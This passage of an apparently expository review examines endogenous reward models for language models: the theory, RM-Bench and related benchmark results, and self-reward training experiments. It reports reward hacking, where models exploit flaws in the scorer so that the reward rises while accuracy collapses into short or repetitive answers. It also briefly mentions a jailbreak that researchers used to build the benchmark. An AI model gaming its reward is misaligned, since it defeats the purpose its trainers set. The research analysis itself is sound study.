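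However, the definition of c includes the starting model. If that model gives its top response a probability of at least c on every prompt, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term is then never larger than the first, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. With c = 0.01, for example, the first term is 10 and the second starts at 10 or less. Fu and colleagues' formula for the number of rounds needed to overcome a bad start confirms this, because it is proportional to log(cκ₀), which is zero or negative. If the starting model is very poor, c is tiny, so the first term is large and stays large through further rounds.

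The theorem also requires realizability, and like the sharpening results, it guarantees confidence, not correctness. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to fit any outside preference, but they also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that description. With exact updates, each round raises the model's probabilities to a power and leaves their order unchanged. If the starting model's most likely answer is a popular misconception, a run that fully meets the guarantee produces a model that repeats the misconception almost every time.

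## What the reward-model benchmarks measured

The error bounds assume that the text a model learned from reflects good judgment. A benchmark can test this more directly by counting how often a scorer rates the better of two responses higher. Li and colleagues tested EndoRM on three collections of response pairs. In their main result, EndoRM averaged 70.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model they tested.

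### How RM-Bench works

Many earlier benchmarks took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. To prevent this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, had GPT-4o write almost all the responses, good and bad. How they obtained a bad response depended on the domain:

- In chat, GPT-4o answered a factual question, and the researchers then used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to insert a factual error. In their example, about Schrödinger's cat, a wrong answer differs from the right one by a single word, "entanglement" in place of "superposition".
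- In math and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt.
- In safety, the better response to a harmful request is GPT-4o's refusal, and the worse one is an answer from an uncensored Llama model. For harmless questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, an answer counts as better than a refusal.

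Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the good response with every style of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the good response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the bad response does.

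Style can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy. In chat, one trained reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, was right in 93% of easy comparisons, 72% of normal ones and 19% of hard ones. It scored a concise correct answer above a wrong one in Markdown only 2% of the time. A scorer based only on style would get all the easy comparisons right and all the hard ones wrong, or the reverse. It would get half of the normal ones right by chance, so its average would be 50%, the same as guessing.

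### EndoRM's scores

The table gives the accuracy of EndoRM, two of the four trained reward models that Li and colleagues list, and their three untrained baselines. EndoRM and the baselines all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. The pairwise judge indicates whether the second response is better than the first, and the pointwise judge scores each response from 1 to 10.

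| Scorer | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 70.2 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Generative verifier | 64.6 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
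| Pairwise judge | 61.4 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| Pointwise judge | 44.2 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 |

EndoRM does only a little better than guessing in math and code, but higher scores in chat and safety raise its average. The trained models aren't much better at math or code. EndoRM scores 53.2% on the 228 code prompts, about 3 points above guessing, and chance alone could produce a gap that size.

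EndoRM's 84.7% in chat is much more impressive, at 13.5 points above the best trained model in the table. But the way Liu and colleagues made these pairs favors scoring by likelihood. GPT-4o first answered normally and then had to make its answer wrong, so the error is a word or claim that fits badly with the rest of the text. A model trained on many texts about Schrödinger's cat gives "superposition" a high probability and "entanglement" a low one. A proponent can fairly count this as knowledge, and as evidence that true claims get higher likelihoods where most of the training text is right. In math and code, GPT-4o produced the correct and incorrect responses in the same way, so both read equally naturally, and EndoRM's advantage almost disappears.

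The safety score probably reflects how Alibaba tuned the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones gives a refusal high probability when RM-Bench counts it as correct. A refusal is also usually recognizable from its first few words, where EndoRM puts most of its weight.

EndoRM is about as sensitive to style as the trained models. Its accuracy falls by 37.5 points from easy to hard comparisons, compared with 42.4 for Skywork. The generative verifier uses the same language model as EndoRM, but its accuracy falls by only 12.9 points, and it is more accurate than EndoRM on the hard comparisons.

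### Problems with the comparison

EndoRM's 0.1-point lead over Skywork depends on how one averages the domain scores. Liu and colleagues weight the four domains equally, which gives Skywork its reported 70.1. The same method gives EndoRM 71.45 rather than the reported 70.2, and it doesn't reproduce the reported averages for the three untrained baselines either. Li and colleagues may have pooled all the prompts, so that math, with 529 prompts, counted about four times as much as chat, with 129. Weighting the domains by number of prompts gives 70.3 for EndoRM and comes within half a point of the reported average for each baseline.

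If that is what happened, the table compares two kinds of average. With pooling throughout, Skywork would score 72.1 and beat EndoRM by almost 2 points. With equal weights throughout, EndoRM would win by 1.4 points. Neither margin says much about which is the better judge, although matching a trained reward model at all would be a good result for a method that needs no further training. (The pointwise judge's hard score is probably a misprint, since it repeats the easy score. A value of 31.1 would fit the reported average.)

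The baselines have another problem. The pointwise judge is right in only 15.5% of code comparisons. If it really picked the wrong code in the other 84.5%, reversing its verdicts would give by far the best code judge in the table.

Ties are a more likely explanation. The judge gives whole-number scores, so two responses often get the same one, and Liu and colleagues' formula counts a comparison as correct only if the better response scores strictly higher. A judge that gave equal scores in 69% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest would have an accuracy of 15.5%. Counting each tie as half correct would raise that to 50%.

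Li and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties. The verifier's 36.8% in code is also suspicious. Two responses should rarely get the same probability of "Yes", but ties would be common if Li and colleagues used the written "YES" or "NO" that their prompt asks for. EndoRM adds up many decimal numbers and almost never ties, so counting ties as errors would lower only the baselines' scores. Part of EndoRM's 5.6-point lead over the verifier may come from this.

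Li and colleagues use one setting of EndoRM's position weights for RM-Bench and another for their second benchmark, without giving a reason. If they tried several settings on each benchmark and kept the best, they used the benchmark's labels, which are themselves preference data, to choose the weights. The reported accuracy would then probably be higher than EndoRM would get on new pairs. Even a small gain from such tuning would be larger than 0.1 points.

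### What plain likelihood scores

Li and colleagues report no result for the log-likelihood alone. The closest experiment is by Liu and colleagues, who used four Tulu models, each trained with DPO on a different preference dataset. They first scored responses in the usual way, by subtracting a reference model's log-likelihood from the tuned model's, and then used the tuned model's log-likelihood alone.

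| Preference dataset | Log-likelihood alone | Reference subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 |

The log-likelihood alone averages 50.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, even though all four models had preference training. Li and colleagues' endogenous reward, which counts every token equally, would do no better with these models. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood adds 6 to 14 points, which supports the view that the useful signal is in the difference between two models.

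Length probably causes much of the trouble. In RM-Bench's chat domain, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed plain-text ones average 351. If every token had a log-probability of −0.5, the totals would be −20 and about −175, so the short answer would score higher regardless of its content. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same effect in rewards based on the likelihood of a reference answer, and includes a version that averages over tokens instead of summing.

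EndoRM's weights also limit the effect of length. With the RM-Bench settings, the weights add up to about 23 for a 351-token response and 13.5 for a 40-token response. The longer response therefore has 1.7 times the total weight of the shorter one, compared with almost 9 times if every token were weighted equally.

This makes it hard to explain EndoRM's 70.2% as the result of a plain log-likelihood score. A scorer that favored short responses would do best on the hard comparisons, where the correct response is usually the shorter one, but EndoRM does best on the easy ones. Something other than the summed log-probabilities must affect its choices. That could be the weights or the soft values that no longer cancel because of them, and neither follows from the proof. A newer, better-tuned language model could also explain part of the gap from the Tulu models.

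### The preference training behind the score

Li and colleagues say that one can elicit the reward from a "base (pre-trained or supervised fine-tuned) model". Their benchmark tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had much more training than such a base model.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes three stages after pretraining. In the first, Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned the models on more than a million examples, keeping only responses that several automatic scoring systems all rated flawless. In the second, the team used DPO on about 150,000 pairs. Responses that passed checks, such as running code or matching a known answer, were the preferred ones, and those that failed were the rejected ones. Human reviewers helped check this data.

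For the third stage, the team trained a conventional reward model on pairs labeled by people and automatic systems using criteria that included truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used it for reinforcement learning, generating eight responses to each query and making the higher-scoring ones more likely.

EndoRM needs no preference data of its own, but the probabilities it uses come from a model trained with an ordinary reward model. DPO's equation implies that such a model's log-likelihood contains the reward it was trained on. Good accuracy on RM-Bench could therefore mean that EndoRM recovers some of the Qwen team's reward model rather than a reward learned in pretraining.

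Li and colleagues put the response they are scoring inside the user's message, after the query, instead of in the assistant's reply. This makes it harder to say how much the tuning contributed. Developers usually train a chat model on the assistant's words, not the user's, so the tuning may affect these probabilities less there. Running the same test on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, would settle this, but they report no benchmark results for a base model.

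### Preferences set by a prompt

Li and colleagues used two datasets to test whether a prompt can change EndoRM's standards. In both, the better response depends on the system prompt, a message placed before the user's query that tells the model how to behave.

On Multifaceted-Bench, EndoRM averages 59.3%, against 56.9% for the pairwise judge, 47.7% for the verifier and 34.4% for the pointwise judge. The verifier and the pointwise judge are again below the 50% expected from guessing. EndoRM comes first in all five groups of prompts, leading the pairwise judge by 0.3 to 6.9 points.

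The data come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They built a training set of 66,000 instructions, called Multifaceted Collection, and a separate benchmark with 921 test cases. Li and colleagues probably used the training set, because the five groups in their results match its sources.

To make it, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each instruction, each describing a user with different values, and then a response to suit each message. For a given system message, the preferred response is the one written for it, and the rejected response is one written for another of the three. Nobody compared the two responses to decide which was better. The scorer sees the system message and has to pick the response written for it.

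The second dataset works similarly. For *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT system prompts telling it to answer as an experienced practitioner in one of four fields. Across 13,000 queries, they counted the answer written for a field as preferred in that field over the answers written for the others. Li and colleagues gave EndoRM the system prompts from that paper's appendix, apparently the ones that had produced the preferred answers. Each row below is EndoRM with one prompt, and each column is a test set.

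| Prompt given to EndoRM | Academy | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Every prompt works best on its own field. The business prompt beats the academy prompt on business questions by only 2 points, but the other differences are large. With the literature prompt, EndoRM rejects the academic answer to academic questions about two times in three. The prompt therefore changes how EndoRM ranks answers, which wouldn't happen with a fixed scorer.

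The test doesn't show whether the scores track quality. Telling a language model to "answer as a professor" should make it assign a higher probability to professorial text, and all the preferred answers in the academy set were written in that style, following that instruction. An answer could match the style and be wrong, and the labels would not reflect the error. Still, matching the requested style is part of what a user with a particular preference wants, and a scorer that couldn't recognize that match would be no use for personalization.

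If the task is to recognize which response a prompt produced, a baseline-relative reward would suit it better than likelihood. This reward is the response's log-probability with the system prompt minus its log-probability without it, and one language model could compute both terms.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) offers a somewhat better test of the same ability. Its second author, Yi-Chen Li, is also the first author of the paper that introduced EndoRM. *RMGAP* criticizes RM-Bench and similar benchmarks for assuming one universal preference. It contains 1,097 test cases with four responses each. Seven language models wrote the responses, following style profiles that specify, for example, how formal, technical and detailed the text should be. A language model was then shown all four responses and, for each one, wrote a new request that only that response would suit. A terse legal definition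 of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise definition, and a long informal explanation goes with a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers.

The scorer therefore never sees the instructions that produced the response, although language models still decide which response is right. Each request also has two paraphrases, to check that small changes of wording don't alter the ranking. Zhou and Li evaluated EndoRM and its rivals with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again:

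| Scorer | Accuracy on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as yes/no verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with EndoRM | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranking all four at once | 58.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as pointwise judge | 43.8 | 20.0 |

The verifier beats EndoRM by 5.5 points here, after losing by about as much on RM-Bench. EndoRM is slightly ahead only in safety. The best trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reaches 70.0% on pairs. The pointwise judge again scores below chance, which is 50% for pairs and 25% for the best of four. Under the published formula, the right response must score strictly higher, so ties count as errors here.

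This test also uses a simpler version of EndoRM, which Zhou and Li define as a discounted sum of log-probabilities, with a discount of 0.93 and no soft values. Its 61.3% is therefore the accuracy of a position-weighted log-likelihood. The RM-Bench comparison lacked this kind of baseline, but the benchmarks differ, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much the soft values add.

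### Reward models trained on web text

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder general benchmark than RM-Bench. RM-Bench takes its prompts from tests that developers already use on finished models. RewardBench 2 was designed to avoid these, and about 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real conversations with chatbots. In most of the benchmark, the scorer has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, scored 77.2%, and the Skywork model from the RM-Bench table scored 73.1%.

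Li and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 but report no score on it. One of its six parts would be especially informative because it consists of questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "indigo". A likelihood-based score will tend to be higher for common answers, so a rare right answer could easily score below a common wrong one.

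Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did use this benchmark in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, to test how well a reward model performs when trained without preference labels. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and trained the model to score the true continuation of each opening above continuations of other openings. They used the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps the scores close to zero, and trained on only 11 million tokens.

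| Starting model | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Base | 33.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Base | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 57.0 |

Fan and colleagues found that training with this method raised the scorer's accuracy by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 points on math. Accuracy also rose on safety, which the training text didn't cover. When they used these reward models to choose among several solutions to math problems, the results were competitive with those of Skywork models trained on curated preferences.

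However, the starting model seems to matter more than the web text. If 7.7 points is the largest average gain for any of the four models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored at least 49.3% before training on any of this text, with a randomly initialized scoring layer. The two scorers built on base models had no preference training at any stage and scored 8 and 11 points above guessing. They are much smaller than the best model in the table, so size could explain some of the gap in their scores.

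The result also depends on where one cuts the text. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence gave the 7.7-point gain, while cutting only between sentences gave a gain of 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to batching: mid-sentence cuts kept more neighboring passages in the same batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to tell from the right one.

This training measures something different from EndoRM. Apart from the penalty, the ideal score is

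log P(continuation | opening) − log P(continuation)

up to a constant for each opening, where the second term is the continuation's probability among all the continuations in the data. A stock phrase that could follow almost anything gets little credit. So one can get a baseline-relative reward from raw text alone, without choosing good demonstrations. What it rewards is relevance to the opening, which helps explain why it works at all as a judge of answers, and perhaps also why it falls well short of reward models that learned from comparisons.

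### The missing experiment

Testing the original claim on RM-Bench would take little computing. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts with six responses each, or 7,962 responses, and a language model needs one pass over each to produce all the logits. The comparison should include:

- The base model Qwen2.5-7B alongside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ideally with a version that has had only supervised fine-tuning. The base model may need a few example exchanges in its prompt to show that an answer should follow.
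- Four scores from each model: the plain log-likelihood, the average log-probability per token, the position-weighted log-likelihood, and EndoRM with its soft values.
- One setting of the position weights for every benchmark, chosen on separate data.
- The same rule for ties and the same kind of average for every scorer, including the trained reward models.

If EndoRM did nearly as well with the base model as with the Instruct model, preference training couldn't be the main source of its accuracy, and Li and colleagues' claim about pretraining would be much stronger. If it did much worse with the base model, that would suggest that most of the reward came from the later training. If EndoRM beat the position-weighted log-likelihood on the same model, the soft values would have to contain useful information even though next-token training doesn't determine them. If the average log-probability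 per token did as well as either, developers could get equally accurate judgments from a score that doesn't depend on a theory of rewards.

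## What happens when a model is trained on its own reward

A benchmark tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two existing responses. Training on the scores is a harder test, because it pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, including responses that exploit a flaw in the scorer. Li and colleagues report one such experiment as their only empirical support for Theorem 2, which gives a smaller bound on the loss of a model trained on its own reward.

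### The experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. One copy of the model wrote solutions of up to 1,024 tokens to problems from the MATH dataset, and a second, frozen copy supplied the endogenous reward. The penalty for departing from the starting model had a coefficient of 0.01. The training algorithm appears to have been GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and makes the above-average responses more likely. This subtraction also removes the prompt's soft value, which is the same for the whole group.

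| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

All five scores went up. Since this is a base model, the gains can't come from earlier preference training, which was a possible explanation for EndoRM's benchmark results. But Li and colleagues report only one run. On MATH-500, the model solved 22 more of the 500 problems, with one attempt at each, so chance could explain a good part of that gain. The gain on Minerva is harder to attribute to chance.

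The result also depends on how researchers test the untrained model. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* reports a score of 46.0% on MATH-500 for the same base model, 17 points lower than Li and colleagues report. The model's average over the five tests in the table is 22.0 in the first paper and 33.0 in the second. This difference in the starting point is almost twice the improvement from training, and presumably comes from different prompts or sampling settings.

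In this experiment the reward depended almost entirely on how a solution began, because EndoRM gave the first 90 tokens 99% of the total weight. GRPO applies the same score to every token of a response, so training can still improve the later steps, but only if solutions with likely openings also tend to end well. The experiment is an odd test of Theorem 2, because the theorem gives all tokens equal weight and is about errors that build up along a response, and this reward hardly measures those errors.

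The only example Li and colleagues give suggests what training may have changed. The problem is to find the smallest positive a for which x³ + ax² + ax + 1 has only real roots, and the answer is 3. Before training, the model derived the right condition on a, but then wrote a Python program to solve it. It couldn't run the program, so it made up an output of 0.0 and continued from that. Li and colleagues describe the solution after training as clear and concise. If many of the gains are of this kind, the model may have learned to write solutions that don't need a code interpreter, which is useful but doesn't require a reward that can recognize correct mathematics.

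A few more runs would have helped distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues did not train with random rewards, with rewards for correct answers, or with the plain log-likelihood, and they did not try a second family of models. They also don't report how long they trained or how the scores changed during training.

### Random rewards on the same model

The lack of a random-reward run matters most, because random rewards are known to raise this model's scores. Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen's math models improved when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's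 gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math.

It isn't obvious why random rewards should do anything, since they favor no response on average. The review describes three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a certain proportion. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, while one with a probability of 2% can only rise to 2.4%. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
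- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and find gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to how capable the model already is.

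*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation sets are so similar. Li and colleagues trained on MATH and tested on MATH-500.

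*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the prompt can matter. The researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens, with and without a preceding instruction to solve a math problem. After 500 steps, the results differed sharply, although neither version contained a problem to solve. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that the prompt brings out useful behavior the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

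If contamination has led a model to memorize a correct solution, the model assigns that solution a high likelihood, so a likelihood reward favors it. The reward would then seem to grade mathematics well on old problems but be much less accurate on new ones. All five of Li and colleagues' tests were public before Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out.

Two points favor Li and colleagues. First, scores rose less on MATH-500, where the evidence of contamination is strongest, than on three of the other four tests. Second, the random-reward experiment must have started from a score below Li and colleagues' 63.0, since adding 29.1 points to 63.0 would give an implausible 92.1. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from fixing a poor match between the model and its prompt, which would leave less room for random rewards to help in Li and colleagues' setup.

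Even so, the experiment shows only that training this model on a reward based on its own likelihoods did no visible harm and probably helped. A stronger claim for the endogenous reward would need evidence that it beats random rewards in the same setup, or that it also works on other models and newer problems.

### A second model family and a newer test

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, by researchers at Peking University, Alibaba and Lanzhou University, comes closer to such a test. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on good examples, then trained it with GRPO on a reward they call EndoR, which they justify with Li and colleagues' theory. EndoR is the average log-probability of a response's tokens under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Unlike EndoRM, it contains no soft values and gives every token the same weight.

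The math models learned from 45,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning on MATH problems. The average in the table covers Li and colleagues' five tests and AIME 2025. TCER is the researchers' corrected reward, which the next part explains.

| Model | Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning only | 22.3 | 82.6 | 44.1 |
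| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | EndoR | 25.4 | 87.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | TCER | 26.1 | 86.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning only | 9.5 | 68.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | EndoR | 13.2 | 70.0 | 31.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | TCER | 15.0 | 71.8 | 33.6 |

EndoR raised Qwen's average by 4.8 points but Llama's by only 1 point. Random rewards also help Qwen more than Llama. The improvement on AIME 2025 is better evidence for the likelihood reward, because the Qwen model can't have seen those problems in pretraining. But the test has only 30 problems, so Llama's 3.7-point gain is about one more problem solved per run. Without AIME 2025, Llama's average rises by just 0.3 points.

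The researchers say that their method needs no external supervision, but they fine-tuned on worked solutions and, during reinforcement learning, added the dataset's reference answer to each group of eight responses. They apparently added reference answers for EndoR too, because its writing scores are identical to those of TCER without the correction. Some of EndoR's gain may therefore come from the reference answers. The paper doesn't include an EndoR run without them or a run with random rewards.

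### Correcting for trivial text

The researchers were mainly interested in writing, where no program can check an answer. They applied EndoR to a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model they had fine-tuned on writing samples and to two existing writing models, DeepWriter-8B and LongWriter-8B. AI judges scored each model on nine measures, and EndoR improved 25 of the 27 scores. It lowered the other two, which were for continuing a story or similar text and for literature and the arts, where predictable prose is a particular drawback.

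Training a model on its own reward can lead to a problem called triviality bias. For a fixed context, the policy that maximizes the expected log-probability always picks the fine-tuned model's most likely token. In practice, the models' entropy fell steadily during training with EndoR, and some responses became wordier and more repetitive.

TCER adds a second term to the log-probability:

r = log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^λ log((π_s + ε)/(π_b + ε))

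Here π_s and π_b are the token's probabilities after and before fine-tuning. The researchers set k = 3 and λ = 2, and use a small ε to keep the ratio finite. The logarithm of the ratio is a reward measured relative to the baseline, and the factor in front of it shrinks toward zero for tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns a probability near 1.

Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 90% to 95% and another's from 5% to 30%. EndoR gives them rewards of −0.05 and −1.20, so it favors the more predictable token. TCER leaves the first reward at −0.05 but raises the second to 1.43. A token that stays at 30% gets no correction, so its reward remains −1.20. TCER therefore raises the reward of a less predictable token only if fine-tuning made that token more likely.

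To check whether this rewards better writing, the researchers had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. For each text, they took the same number of top-scoring sentences under each reward. EndoR's top-scoring sentences included 20.7% of the models' picks, and TCER's included 35.8%. EndoR's average score was slightly lower for the excellent sentences (−1.11) than for the ordinary ones (−1.08).

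The paper doesn't report how many of the judges' picks a random choice of sentences would have found. In its two printed examples, the judges picked 5 of 19 lines and 5 of 20, so choosing at random would find about a quarter of them. If those examples are typical, EndoR does no better than chance at finding the best sentences within a text. It could still be useful for comparing whole responses, which is how the researchers used it in training.

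They also tried TCER with parts removed. This table averages the nine writing scores for the Qwen model.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 72.3 |
| Log-probability alone (EndoR) | 74.2 |
| Correction alone | 68.3 |
| Log-probability plus ungated correction | 72.3 |
| Full TCER | 75.9 |
| Full TCER without reference answers | 75.2 |

On all nine measures, the correction alone made the model worse than it was after fine-tuning. This fits poorly with the view that the useful reward lies in the difference between two models. The Dense-Path REINFORCE experiments showed the opposite pattern, where a difference in log-probabilities improved the models and the log-probability alone mostly hurt them.

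The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. EndoR averages over tokens, so it doesn't have the incentive to stop early that undermines a summed log-likelihood. Its correction gives almost no credit for tokens that the model is rightly sure of, so it isn't a plain difference. The researchers didn't test the plain difference by itself, but adding it to the log-probability without the gate eliminated EndoR's entire gain. Subtracting a reference therefore doesn't reliably help in every setup.

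TCER doesn't remove the cause of triviality bias either. The argument that the best policy always picks one token works for any fixed token reward, including TCER, because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. The correction only changes which token that is. The paper's proof that TCER gives varied text a higher reward treats the correction as always positive, but it can be negative. If fine-tuning lowers a token's probability from 60% to 30%, its correction is −1.02, so text full of such tokens scores worse. In the experiments, however, entropy did fall more slowly with TCER than with EndoR.

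### When gains turn into collapse

The gains so far come from fairly short training runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studies what happens when training continues. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program usually compares each answer with a known solution. The unsupervised version has no known solution, so it bases the reward on the model's confidence or on agreement among several of its answers.

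Their theory treats all these rewards as ways of sharpening the model's initial distribution. They work it out in detail for majority voting, where a response gets a reward of 1 if it has the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. With a penalty coefficient of β, the best policy multiplies the probability of the most common answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 1, that answer's share would rise from 40% to 64% after one full step, 83% after two and 93% after three. Training therefore helps only on problems where the most common answer is right.

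(Their convergence theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. It assumes only that the majority's share grows at every step, and a share could keep growing while never passing 50%.)

In their main experiments, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. At first, training with majority voting as the reward worked as well as training on correct answers, or better, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

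How a model failed depended on the formula:

- A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to shorter and shorter answers.
- Rewards that averaged log-probability or entropy over tokens led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- Majority voting declined slowly. So did self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

With equal token weights, the endogenous reward should also favor short answers. EndoR uses the same average log-probability that led to repetition.

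He and colleagues computed the reward with the model they were training, so the reward changed along with the model, whereas Li and colleagues and the TCER researchers used frozen copies. A frozen reward with a penalty has a fixed optimum that still spreads probability over several responses, so training may settle there instead of collapsing. The 1,000-step figure therefore doesn't apply to EndoRM. But Li and colleagues' penalty is so weak that, at the optimum, the model would almost always give the most likely response.

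He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether it was right or wrong. The most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Yet training on wrong answers sometimes helped with other problems. The researchers picked 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and trained the model on its majority votes. The votes stayed wrong almost throughout training, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The reward can't have taught the model which answers were correct, so the improvement must have come from something more general, such as a better format or less random variation. The rise in test scores that Li and colleagues found therefore doesn't prove that their reward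 was accurate, even on the training problems.

Small datasets also prevented collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for all 600 steps, while with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. He et al. think a model can become overconfident about a few problems without changing much overall. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems at the time of use. When they trained a model on the 40 AMC 2023 problems without answers, accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024.

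How long a model can train on its own reward before collapsing depends heavily on its earlier training. With majority voting on the full dataset, the share of correct rewards fell to almost nothing by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both base models. A version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning lasted longer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the share stayed above 80% throughout. In both families the fine-tuned model had the more reliable reward, which counts against the idea that pretraining alone supplies a dependable one. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

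He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The models wrote solutions and then judged whether they were correct. Using these verdicts as rewards gave much higher accuracy than rewarding the models' confidence, measured by average log-probability. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200 and then recovered, while the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising.

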